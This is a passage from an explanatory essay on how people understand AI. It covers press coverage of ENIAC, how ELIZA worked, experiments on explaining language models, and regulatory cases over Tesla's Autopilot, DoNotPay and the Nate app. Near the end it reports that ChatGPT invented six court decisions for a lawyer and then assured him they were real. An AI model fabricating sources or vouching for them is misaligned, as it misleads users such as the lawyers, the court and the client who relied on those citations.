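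The slogan has one advantage over calling computers brains. If a computer does only what someone told it to do, a customer with a wrong bill can ask who gave the instruction. But the slogan also suggests that the person who gave the instruction must have foreseen the result, which was already doubtful in 1951 and is false of today's chatbots. Like "just autocomplete", it can be literally accurate and still give people the wrong expectations.

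### Counting brains and magic words

Dianne Martin, a computer scientist at George Washington University, argued in "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine" (1993) that the press had given the public a false idea of computers. She adapted part of that article for her 1995 study of ENIAC, which used 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She mainly analysed the headlines, reasoning that many people read nothing else. She used the headlines' nouns, adjectives and verbs to derive five images of the machine (brain, robot, human, calculator and computer) and four qualities (fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious).

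Martin gives no totals for these categories, so we cannot tell how common each was. She prints 36 headlines as examples. Ten contain the word "brain", though one of these refers to the "brain child" of a man from Johns Hopkins University, meaning his invention. Many of the rest are excited but accurate, such as "World's Fastest Calculator Cuts Year's Task to Hours". The cuttings came from papers of Mauchly and another computer pioneer, John Atanasoff, that had become evidence in a lawsuit. Martin assumed that the cuttings were representative, but people may be more likely to keep a striking article than a dull one.

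In a 1995 article, the sociologist William Stahl examined magical language in later coverage of computers in *Time*, which had a circulation of about 4.6 million in the mid-1980s. Rowson (2015), in *rMA Thesis Conference 2015*, builds on his work and describes the magazine's April 1984 cover, which shows Bill Gates of Microsoft with a floppy disk floating on his finger and calls software the "magic inside the machine". *The Age of Miracle Chips*, published earlier in *Time*, referred to people "outside the electronic priesthood".

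Rowson notes that programmers had been calling their work a "black art", and themselves high priests, for decades before *Time* used similar language. In *You Will*, Kitalong (2000) found magical terms in advertisements and technical writing as well as in journalism, and wanted students to look for them in their own work.

Researchers who look for magical language will find it, but it may not be the main message. In *Not So Revolutionary After All*, Kelly (2009) instead classified 83 feature stories and 233 advertisements by the idea that dominated each one's headline and opening paragraphs. They came from 14 American magazines published between 1974 and 1997.

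| Dominant idea | Advertisements | Feature stories |
|---|---:|---:|
| The computer as a tool or appliance | 71% | 30% |
| Learning and computer literacy | 9% | 12% |

Among the feature stories, 16% presented the computer mainly as something personal or human-like, and 13% were mainly about the future. Kelly's results suggest that readers of these magazines saw the computer presented as a tool far more often than as a wonder. This does not contradict Stahl's argument, because an article can call a computer magic in one sentence and spend the rest explaining how to do household accounts.

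### What readers believed

Studies of press coverage show what people could have read, but not who read it, believed it or thought it was a joke. A reader could laugh at the *New York Post* headline "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet" without expecting machines to look after children.

Martin drew on opinion surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991. She reports that in each survey a significant number of people still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines". They agreed, for example, that computers can think as people do, or that "there is no limit to what these machines can do". The second statement is close to the magic-box view. Martin points out that the press had been printing these same images.

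The resemblance does not prove that the headlines caused the beliefs. The first of these surveys took place 17 years after the ENIAC stories, and by then people had also seen films, advertisements and some remarkable machines. Respondents were also agreeing with phrases the pollsters had written, such as "electronic brain machines". Some of the statements are hardly mistakes. A person who said that computers "stagger your imagination" was describing a feeling, and it was a reasonable one to have about a machine that did three days' work in 20 seconds. Better evidence would come from surveying the same people before and after a burst of coverage, or from comparing towns whose newspapers described the same machine differently.

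Other questions from the period were about computers' power over people more than their intelligence. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), 92% of adults agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers, and more than a third felt that computers dehumanise society to some extent. People could hold both views and still think computers were very stupid, for example because their electricity bills were repeatedly wrong.

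## ELIZA: explaining how a program works

Scientists who disliked hearing computers called electronic brains mostly responded with slogans or short talks. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried a fuller explanation. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English and is now usually called the first chatbot. He then published its rules in enough detail for readers to work out its replies by hand.

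Weizenbaum (1966) opened *ELIZA* by saying that a program can dazzle even an experienced observer, but that "its magic crumbles away" once someone explains its workings in plain language. The observer sees a collection of simple procedures, thinks "I could have written that", and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his paper to make readers reassess ELIZA in this way, and added that few programs had ever needed it more.

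In a 1962 magazine article, Weizenbaum credited Marvin Minsky with the observation that behaviour seems intelligent to people who cannot understand it. Weizenbaum added that when they do understand it, they often feel a little fooled. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes the article at length. Alan Turing had written much the same in 1948, saying that "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict (quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, 2025).

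### How ELIZA produced a reply

Users typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a mainframe computer, and the same typewriter printed the reply. The program composed its replies using a *script*, a separate list of keywords and rules. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who lets the patient lead the conversation.

Suppose a user types "My mother takes care of me", a line from the sample conversation in Weizenbaum's paper. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its list of keywords. Some keywords have a rank, and the highest-ranking one, here "my", decides which rules apply. As it reads, the program also swaps "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", which gives "your mother takes care of you".

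The program then tries the *decomposition rules* for that keyword. Each is a pattern that splits a sentence into numbered parts. The first pattern for "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), in which a zero stands for any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY for any word that the script labels as a family member. The sentence fits:

| Part | What the pattern requires | What it finds |
|---:|---|---|
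| 1 | Any words | Nothing |
| 2 | "Your" | YOUR |
| 3 | Any words | Nothing |
| 4 | A family member | MOTHER |
| 5 | Any words | TAKES CARE OF YOU |

Finally the program applies a *reassembly rule*, a template for the reply. The template here is WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5, and the program replaces the 5 with the fifth part. It prints "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU".

The pattern has four templates, which the program uses in turn. It had used the first a moment earlier, when the user mentioned her mother and it printed "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY". When she answers the new question with "My father", it uses the third and prints "YOUR FATHER". The program is only working down a list, though it looks like a therapist following up each answer. Given "My mother died last year", the second template would have printed "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY DIED LAST YEAR".

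If a sentence contains no keyword, the program usually prints a fallback phrase such as "PLEASE GO ON", but sometimes it prints a reply it saved earlier. It prepares and saves one of these extra replies whenever "my" is the top keyword in a sentence. At the end of the sample conversation, the user types a single word, "Bullies", which is not a keyword. The program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here, which she had mentioned near the start. This was the oldest reply it had saved, though it looks like a shrewd connection between the bullies and the boyfriend.

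The explanation also shows what ELIZA cannot do. Weizenbaum proposed that the test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what someone says, not whether they can keep a conversation going. ELIZA threw away nearly everything users typed, so it had little to draw conclusions from.

The role of therapist concealed ELIZA's lack of knowledge and purpose, because users supplied both. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes a 1984 interview in which Weizenbaum said that with ten more minutes' thought he might have chosen a bartender instead of a therapist.

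Many people later saw the rules of a program like ELIZA for themselves. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the magazine *Creative Computing* printed an imitation in 1977, only a couple of pages long, for home computer owners to type in. The original code disappeared from view for about 50 years, until researchers found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. The code lacked some features that his paper describes, and Lane and colleagues had to write several missing parts. In December 2024 they got it to hold conversations again on a simulated 1960s computer.

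### The secretary who asked for privacy

Weizenbaum soon had reason to doubt that people would treat ELIZA as a program even when they knew it was one. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) reports that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time, asked to try it. She knew she was talking to a machine, but after typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room.

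Weizenbaum told the story again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he wrote that short exposures to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story has since become the standard evidence that people confide in a program even when they know how it works.

There is little evidence for the story. Berry and Ciston (2024), members of a research group called the ELIZA archaeology project, tried to find out who the secretary was. They point out that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the sample conversation, who may be a different person. They also found that Weizenbaum had tidied up that conversation before publishing it. In a version from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, and her mother does not appear.

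Berry and Ciston considered whether both women might be composites or inventions. In August 2024 they added that they were now highly certain that they knew the secretary's name, but did not publish it. So she probably existed, but Weizenbaum remains the only known source for what she said. His accounts also differ. In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, he says that he called her into his office and sat her down at the keyboard, whereas in 1967 he wrote that the idea was hers.

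Even if every detail of the story is true, it doesn't show that the secretary thought ELIZA understood her. Many people would ask their boss to stop reading over their shoulder, whatever they were typing. In his 1967 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that he told new users to imagine a personal problem and pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist, so some apparent confessions may have been acting. The secretary had watched him write the program and knew it was a machine, but he never says that she had read the script, so she may not have known its rules.

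IEEE Spectrum reports that users still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum had explained to them how the program worked. That would count directly against his 1966 claim, but the article gives no source for it. The article also credits Weizenbaum with the term "Eliza effect", which Berry and Ciston say came later.

The reaction of psychiatrists is better evidence that knowing how a program works does not determine what people want from it. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum called many of them "instant converts" who urged him to develop ELIZA for treating patients. His former collaborator Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who wrote conversation programs himself, was among those who wanted computers to give therapy. Weizenbaum called the idea obscene. John McCarthy replied that using such programs would be moral if it cured people. One can agree with McCarthy without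 believing that a program understands patients.

### The ELIZA effect

Berry and Ciston quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 definition of the *ELIZA effect* as people's tendency to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, such as a computer's words. An explanation might correct this mistaken belief.

People can also respond socially to a program without any mistaken belief about it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises experiments from the 1990s by Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and others. Participants were polite to computers that were polite to them and favoured computers assigned to their team, even when they denied that a computer deserved such treatment. An explanation could not have corrected their beliefs about computers, which were already right.

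Shrager argues that this might happen because ELIZA's users were working out what the other side meant from incomplete evidence, as people do in every conversation. People could not follow a conversation without doing this, so knowing the program's rules will not make them stop. This fits Mishra and Henriksen's comparison of chatbots to an optical illusion.

Shrager also thinks Weizenbaum built ELIZA mainly as a tool for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines. The 1966 paper proposes experiments of this kind, such as making the program gradually worse to find when users stop believing in it. Weizenbaum drafted an outline of further experiments but apparently never carried them out. He therefore tested neither his claim about explanation nor the anecdote that seems to contradict it.

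Teachers should worry more about what people believe and check than about whether they are polite to a chatbot. Thanking it does no harm to someone who still checks its answers, but copying a date it made up into a report is a real mistake. Confiding in a chatbot is riskier than being polite to it, because it can leave a record. Lane and colleagues report that Weizenbaum's papers contain many conversations with ELIZA, several of which he had edited by hand.

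### Explaining a language model

Recent experiments come closer to testing Weizenbaum's claim. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One video explained how a language model generates text, another presented language models as useful tools, and the third presented them as possible companions. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, the extent to which the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

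The explanation did not measurably lower these ratings. The companion video raised them to an average of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of emotional capacities averaged only 1.75 across all groups, so there was little to correct. The explanation had plenty of room to lower the ratings of cognitive capacities, which averaged 4.60, but the models plainly have some of these capacities, such as doing computations.

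Nine months later, 604 new participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers contained a contradiction, such as the claims that divers can visit a sunken city and that diving there is banned. People who had seen the explanation accepted 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. They accepted consistent answers about as often as everyone else, and the video did not clearly change how much people relied on the chatbot overall.

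So the explanation seems to have made people slightly more alert to a visible fault without changing what they thought the model was. Chen and colleagues did not test whether it also helped people reject answers that were wrong but consistent, which are harder to notice. They also did not measure whether people confided in the chatbot, so the result has little bearing on the secretary's case.

Using the chatbot had its own effect on the ratings. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who rated the models after working through the questions gave them lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them before (5.41 against 5.83). The difference was similar among people who had seen the tool video. A few bad answers may therefore do more to lower these ratings than a description of the mechanism, although this chatbot contradicted itself far more often than a real one would.

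Showing users a chatbot's "thinking" can even make it seem more like a person. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), some users saw emotionally supportive thinking, while the chatbot's suggestions stayed as neutral as in the other versions. Several of these users compared it to a friend or called it "real", though others found it patronising or weird. The displayed text read like a caring person's thoughts, so it was not an explanation in Weizenbaum's sense.

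The effect of an explanation may also wear off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's advice to step back from a conversation periodically and remember how the system works. This advice is more modest than Weizenbaum's claim, because it assumes the impression of a mind will keep coming back.

An explanation of how a language model works is much less useful than an explanation of ELIZA. Anyone with the DOCTOR script can work out the program's next reply by hand and see why it would mishandle a death in the family. Someone who learns that a language model predicts the next token still can't tell what it will answer or which problems it can solve. They also can't think "I could have written that", because nobody wrote the detailed rules that the model follows.

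As early as 1962, Weizenbaum joked that programs so complex that "the author himself loses track" obviously have the highest IQs. In 2008 he told a panel that nobody could understand the software in everyday use any more, and called this a great danger.

People who apply the explanation of ELIZA to today's chatbots can also underrate them. Shrager wrote in 2024 that language models become "essentially as lost as ELIZA" when a conversation changes direction or refers back to something earlier. Current chatbots routinely handle both. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that ChatGPT encourages the ELIZA effect by misleading users about how it works, but that ChatGPT, unlike ELIZA, is not a simple system.

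Weizenbaum's opening claim also has a weakness. ELIZA belonged on the shelf of curios because its rules showed that it could not draw conclusions, not merely because someone had explained it. A chess program that beats its author will still beat him after he has explained every line of its code. Researchers call the opposite of the ELIZA effect the *AI effect*, the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence.

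Weizenbaum's second remedy was to change the program. In 1967 he wrote that ELIZA should reveal its misunderstandings instead of concealing them, and he demonstrated a version that did. When a user gave the radius of a ball and asked for its area, the program asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. The user said no, so it asked about a sphere, and it calculated the area only after the user agreed. When a sentence matched none of its patterns, it printed a message saying that it did not understand. A language model can always produce another token, so it doesn't fail in this way, and its developers have to find some other sign that an answer may be wrong.

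## Autopilot and the robot lawyer: product claims and regulators

Weizenbaum could publish ELIZA's weaknesses because he was not selling it. Companies have less reason to be frank, and may gain if customers overestimate what their products can do. Consumer law can address this even if customers never learn how AI works, because a regulator can order a company to stop making a false claim and punish it if it continues.

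The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main national consumer regulator in the United States. In the *Reply in Support of Complaint Counsel's Motion for Summary Decision*, a brief from a case about tax software that Intuit advertised as free, the FTC's lawyers apply the agency's usual test for deception. They argue that Intuit conveyed a particular claim, that the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that it is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. Because the claim only has to be likely to mislead, the lawyers do not have to find a customer who was misled. Companies must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so an unsupported claim can break the law even if it turns out to be true.

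A regulator can judge these claims without examining how the AI works internally, as long as it knows what the company promised, what customers took that to mean and what the product does.

### What drivers thought Autopilot allowed

Tesla, the American maker of electric cars, called its driver-assistance system Autopilot. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes the two main features of such systems in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane centring continually adjusts the steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Engineers call this combination Level 2 automation, in which the driver is still responsible for watching the road.

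Autopilot also required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel essentially all the time. Sensors in the wheel checked for hands, and from 2021 a camera checked whether the driver was looking at the road. Tesla's manual called the steering function a "hands-on feature", according to Claims Journal (2019).

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey on how drivers interpret names such as Autopilot. IIHS asked 2,005 American drivers what would be safe to do while a Level 2 system was running. Interviewers gave each driver two of five product names, chosen at random, without the brand or any description, so each name drew about 800 sets of answers. According to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called Autopilot, compared with 33%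 for ProPilot Assist (Nissan) and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura).

Because drivers were randomly assigned the names they heard, the names themselves must have caused most of these differences. Teoh found that Autopilot ranked highest for every behaviour in the survey, while the other four names differed much less from one another. People were more willing to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot than with Cadillac's Super Cruise, one of the other four, even though Super Cruise was designed to allow this in the right conditions.

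About 6% of respondents thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, Digital Trends reports. Some may have been joking or not listening. Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent its owners or people with experience of Autopilot, and that anyone opposed to the name should presumably oppose "automobile" too. The first point is fair, since few respondents had driven a car with such a system. But much of a name's influence comes before the sale, when buyers have not yet used the product.

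IIHS later surveyed owners as well and found that many did not understand their cars' limits. It asked about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, about 200 for each, how they behaved while it was on. In the 2022 report, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

We can't tell from this survey whether the word "Assist" explains the low figure among Nissan's customers. The owners had chosen their own cars, and they differed in age and sex. The cars' systems and advertising differed too. Cadillac's television commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, and its customers were the most relaxed, though the name Super Cruise had not seemed especially misleading in 2018.

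### The California case

In May 2018, campaigners asked the FTC to investigate the name Autopilot. In a second letter in July 2019, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) complained that neither the FTC nor California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had acted. They blamed Tesla's marketing for three deaths since the first letter. The DMV, which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, opened an investigation in 2021 and brought formal accusations in November 2023.

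The case concerned Tesla's website from May 2021. Tesla was selling Autopilot and a more advanced package called Full Self-Driving Capability. The site described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) points out that the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published those words, and still could not in December 2025.

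Tesla's lawyers said it was "impossible for a reasonable consumer to be misled" because the website also told buyers that the features "require active driver supervision", according to Newswav's *Tesla faces ban from selling cars in California*. WardsAuto reports that Tesla also argued that "self-driving" was aspirational rather than deceptive, that the state had implicitly approved the names by allowing them for years, and that banning them would infringe the company's right to free speech.

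The argument about supervision is the strongest, since a person spending thousands of dollars will probably read more than the name. The drivers in the 2018 survey heard only names, so it can't show how many would have changed their minds after reading the website. Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims* reports the DMV's reply that fine print elsewhere does not excuse a misleading headline. Tesla's own evidence partly supported the DMV. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, a poll by Tesla's expert found that the names at least partly confused about a third of buyers. The article is harshly critical of Tesla and does not give the poll's questions.

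Calling the name aspirational amounts to saying it describes a future product. The Navy's 1958 forecasts for the perceptron were also aspirational, and many have since come true, but nobody was paying a monthly fee for a perceptron or relying on one to drive at motorway speed. A buyer of the car may do both, and so needs to know what it can do today.

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla. Electrek quotes the judge as finding that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, and that Full Self-Driving was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The findings differ because "Autopilot" has an accurate reading, while "Full Self-Driving" does not. Pilots know that an aircraft's autopilot needs watching, but the word can still mislead a driver who has only flown as a passenger.

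The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and to sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently dropped the threat to suspend the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already begun calling the other package Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state, so there would be no suspension.

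Tesla sued the DMV the same month, asking a Los Angeles court to cancel the order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). According to Electrek, Tesla argues that the DMV never proved consumers were confused about whether a car needed a human at the wheel, and that the agency had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. If the courts demand proof of actual confusion, regulators will need something like the IIHS surveys, which take time, in every case of this kind.

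Customers seeking their money back have a harder task than the DMV did. California buyers sued separately over Tesla's statement that cars built since October 2016 had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. A judge allowed thousands of them to sue together because they had probably seen the statement on Tesla's website. In October 2026 a federal appeals court reversed this because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen it. Without a class action, few buyers could afford to sue over the price of a software package. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether the statement was false. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

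Lawsuits over crashes have led to much larger sums. In August 2025 a jury awarded $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The threat of such awards may well influence a company more than a 30-day suspension that never takes effect, but juries grant them only after someone has been hurt.

### Whether a new name or a warning changes behaviour

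Tesla needs official approval for its "Full Self-Driving Supervised" system in Europe. Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading because the driver has to pay attention at all times. In October 2026 Tesla began calling the product Tesla Assisted Driving on its European websites but kept the old name on its American site.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, compared the new German page with the American one and found that it was mostly a translation with the name replaced. Tesla still tells customers that the car will drive them "almost anywhere" under active supervision, and still ends the page with a section titled "The future is autonomous". It also claims that the system is seven times safer than human drivers, though a footnote specifies that this is relative to an estimated American average. The new page will probably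 give readers a better idea of who is responsible for the car, but much the same idea of how good it is.

Nobody yet knows whether the new name will make drivers more careful. The 2018 survey shows that names affect what people say is safe, but it did not measure how they drive. Neither IIHS survey followed the same drivers before and after a name change. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Dutch regulators, who approved the system in April 2026, said their version was more restrictive than the American one, so comparing Europe with America will not settle the question either. A better test would give drivers identical cars, randomly assign the name shown on the screen and in the manual, and record how often they look away from the road.

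The evidence on warnings is discouraging. By 2022 owners had the manuals and years of news stories about crashes, and many had also received alerts from the car. Still, about half of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Some would no doubt have been more careless without the warnings, but the survey included no comparable group of unwarned drivers.

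Changing what the car does looks more promising. Autopilot and Super Cruise both had a *lockout*, which switched the system off after a driver ignored repeated alerts and prevented an immediate restart. About 40% of their users said the system had once switched off and would not restart, though some were confusing a lockout with an ordinary pause. During a lockout, drivers have to steer, whatever they believe about the system. After interviewers explained the purpose of lockouts, most of the users IIHS surveyed agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer. The high number of lockouts also suggests that many drivers had ignored every earlier alert, so the threat of a lockout is evidently not enough to keep every driver watching the road.

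### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold an online subscription that it promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". Customers could ask its chatbot for legal advice and documents to use in their own disputes. The Verge quotes its promise to "replace the $200-billion-dollar legal industry with artificial intelligence". The company planned to use its AI in a courtroom, but dropped the idea in early 2023 after threats from state bar associations, which regulate lawyers.

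Its website displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that said the robot lawyer could do much the same as human lawyers, if not more. According to Gizmodo, the FTC found that the words came from the newspaper's High School Insider site, where students post their own articles.

The FTC announced a complaint against DoNotPay in September 2024. Its main charge was that the company had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" worked at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to judge the quality and accuracy of the law-related features. The FTC did not try to show that the advice was bad. According to the complaint, none of the technology had been trained on a comprehensive and current collection of laws and court decisions. The FTC also charged that DoNotPay had falsely or misleadingly claimed both that the service could check a small business's website for breaches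 of the law using only the customer's email address, and that a general membership included certain features.

DoNotPay settled with the FTC, which approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. The order required the company to pay $193,000 and tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer without enough evidence. DoNotPay admitted no liability. In ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, a spokesperson says the complaint concerned a few hundred customers out of millions, and services the company had long since discontinued.

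In public comments before the order became final, two advocacy groups asked the FTC to add requirements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate and a detailed explanation of how the AI works. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted independent audits. The FTC (2025) refused all the requests in its reply letters. It said the ban on unsupported claims was enough, because the company must now have "competent and reliable evidence", of a quality that experts in the field accept, before it makes any claim about performance.

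The refusal to require an explanation seems sensible, because an explanation would not tell a customer whether a letter to a landlord is legally sound. Having lawyers mark 200 such letters would give a useful answer. The refusal of audits is harder to defend, because without them the agency will usually discover that a company has no evidence for its claims only after it has sold the product, which is how this case began.

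The order also will not go out of date, unlike most ways of correcting the public's view of AI. If a later version of DoNotPay's program can do a lawyer's work, the company is free to run the tests and advertise the results, because the FTC did not say that a program cannot do that work. A 2021 leaflet telling customers that AI can't draft a contract would have had to be withdrawn long ago.

The complaint was part of Operation AI Comply, a group of cases the FTC announced in September 2024 against companies that used AI to deceive people or made deceptive claims about it. The agency continued to bring such cases after the change of president in January 2025. In April it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text.

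In December 2025, however, the FTC cancelled one of the original orders, against Rytr, a company it had accused of selling a writing tool that could produce detailed fake customer reviews. The agency said that its complaint had not shown a breach of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. The case was about what customers might do with a tool that worked, so cancelling the order did not weaken the rule against exaggerating what a tool can do.

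### People doing the work of AI

A company can also mislead people about whether it is using AI at all. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced fraud charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). When a user tapped "buy" for an item on any shop's website, Nate was supposed to use AI to choose the size, fill in the address and card details and complete the purchase.

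According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that the app worked "without human intervention" except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but they never got it to complete purchases consistently. These are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted.

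In the Searchlight survey, 6% of Americans thought that a person in the background writes a chatbot's replies. They were wrong about chatbots, but if the charges in the Nate case are true, Nate's product did rely on people working in the background.

The Nate case also shows the limits of testing a black box only by its outputs. A tester might have ordered a thousand pairs of shoes through the app and received them all, but only someone with a view of the company's internal operations could have learned whether software or a person placed the orders. Investors did ask, and prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret. People who expect AI to be incomprehensible have little reason to find such secrecy suspicious.

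The difference mattered more to investors than to most shoppers. Software can handle another million orders at little extra cost, but a call centre needs more staff, so investors were judging the business on a false idea of its costs. Shoppers received their orders either way, though some would surely have objected to a stranger entering their card details.

### Promises that regulators leave alone

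All these cases involved claims that someone could check, such as what a driver has to do, whether anyone tested the advice, or who completed the purchase. Regulators find it much harder to act on vague promises such as "The future is autonomous", a forecast that nobody can yet prove false. American law also generally allows *puffery*, which is boastful praise that no reasonable customer would take literally. A company can therefore remove the checkable claims from an advertisement and keep the futuristic imagery and the word "revolutionary".

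Advertising law also doesn't cover most of what people hear about AI. The *Boston Post* was not selling ENIAC when it printed "No problem too tough for Robot", and today's filmmakers, journalists and excited friends aren't selling AI either. A customer who already believes that AI can do anything may buy a product without reading any false claims about it, and the seller usually has no duty to correct him. If mystery makes some people want a product more, a company can profit by explaining little about it.

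These laws also don't help people who expect too little of AI. The FTC can punish a company for exaggerating its chatbot's legal skill, but it does not correct a tenant who refuses useful help because he has heard that all such programs are frauds. Matthew Podolsky, the acting US attorney who announced the charges against Saniger, argued that this kind of deception makes investors sceptical of real breakthroughs. He gave no evidence for this, but such scepticism would be reasonable in anyone who had invested in Nate.

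## Lawyers who took a chatbot for a search engine

Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about 30 years' experience, first used ChatGPT in early 2023, to research a client's case against the airline Avianca. It invented six court decisions, which his firm cited to a federal judge. Schwartz had learned about ChatGPT from press reports and his family, so rules on advertising could not have protected him. Judge P. Kevin Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca*, dated 22 June 2023, quotes Schwartz's prompts and testimony.

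The client, Roberto Mata, said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late, because an international treaty sets a two-year limit. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended that limit. His firm worked mainly in state courts, and its subscription to the legal database Fastcase gave it limited access to federal decisions. He used ChatGPT instead, which he "falsely assumed was like a super search engine".

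His first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. ChatGPT responded with general statements about the law and cited no cases. He then told it to "provide case law in support", and later typed "show me specific holdings", "show me more cases" and "give me some cases". Castel writes that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

One invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, a citation to a real series of law reports and a panel of three real judges. The docket number belonged to another case, and one of the judges sat on a different court. The decision began as a claim over a man's death and became a claim by another man whose flight was overbooked. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

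Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after reading it only for style. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases it cited. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and Schwartz put together excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two paid legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In May he suggested these answers had misled him into relying on the cases. In June he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answers confirmed his suspicion.

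Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. He punished them partly for their delay in admitting the mistake, writing that things would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted it in March or April.

### Why the mistake made sense to him

In the Searchlight survey, 45% of Americans thought that a chatbot looks up stored documents. A database can return the wrong document or an outdated one, but it can't write a new one. Someone who believes a chatbot works this way, and receives a court decision complete with judges and quotations, will ask whether it is relevant, not whether it exists. Schwartz testified that he "just was not thinking that the case could be fabricated".

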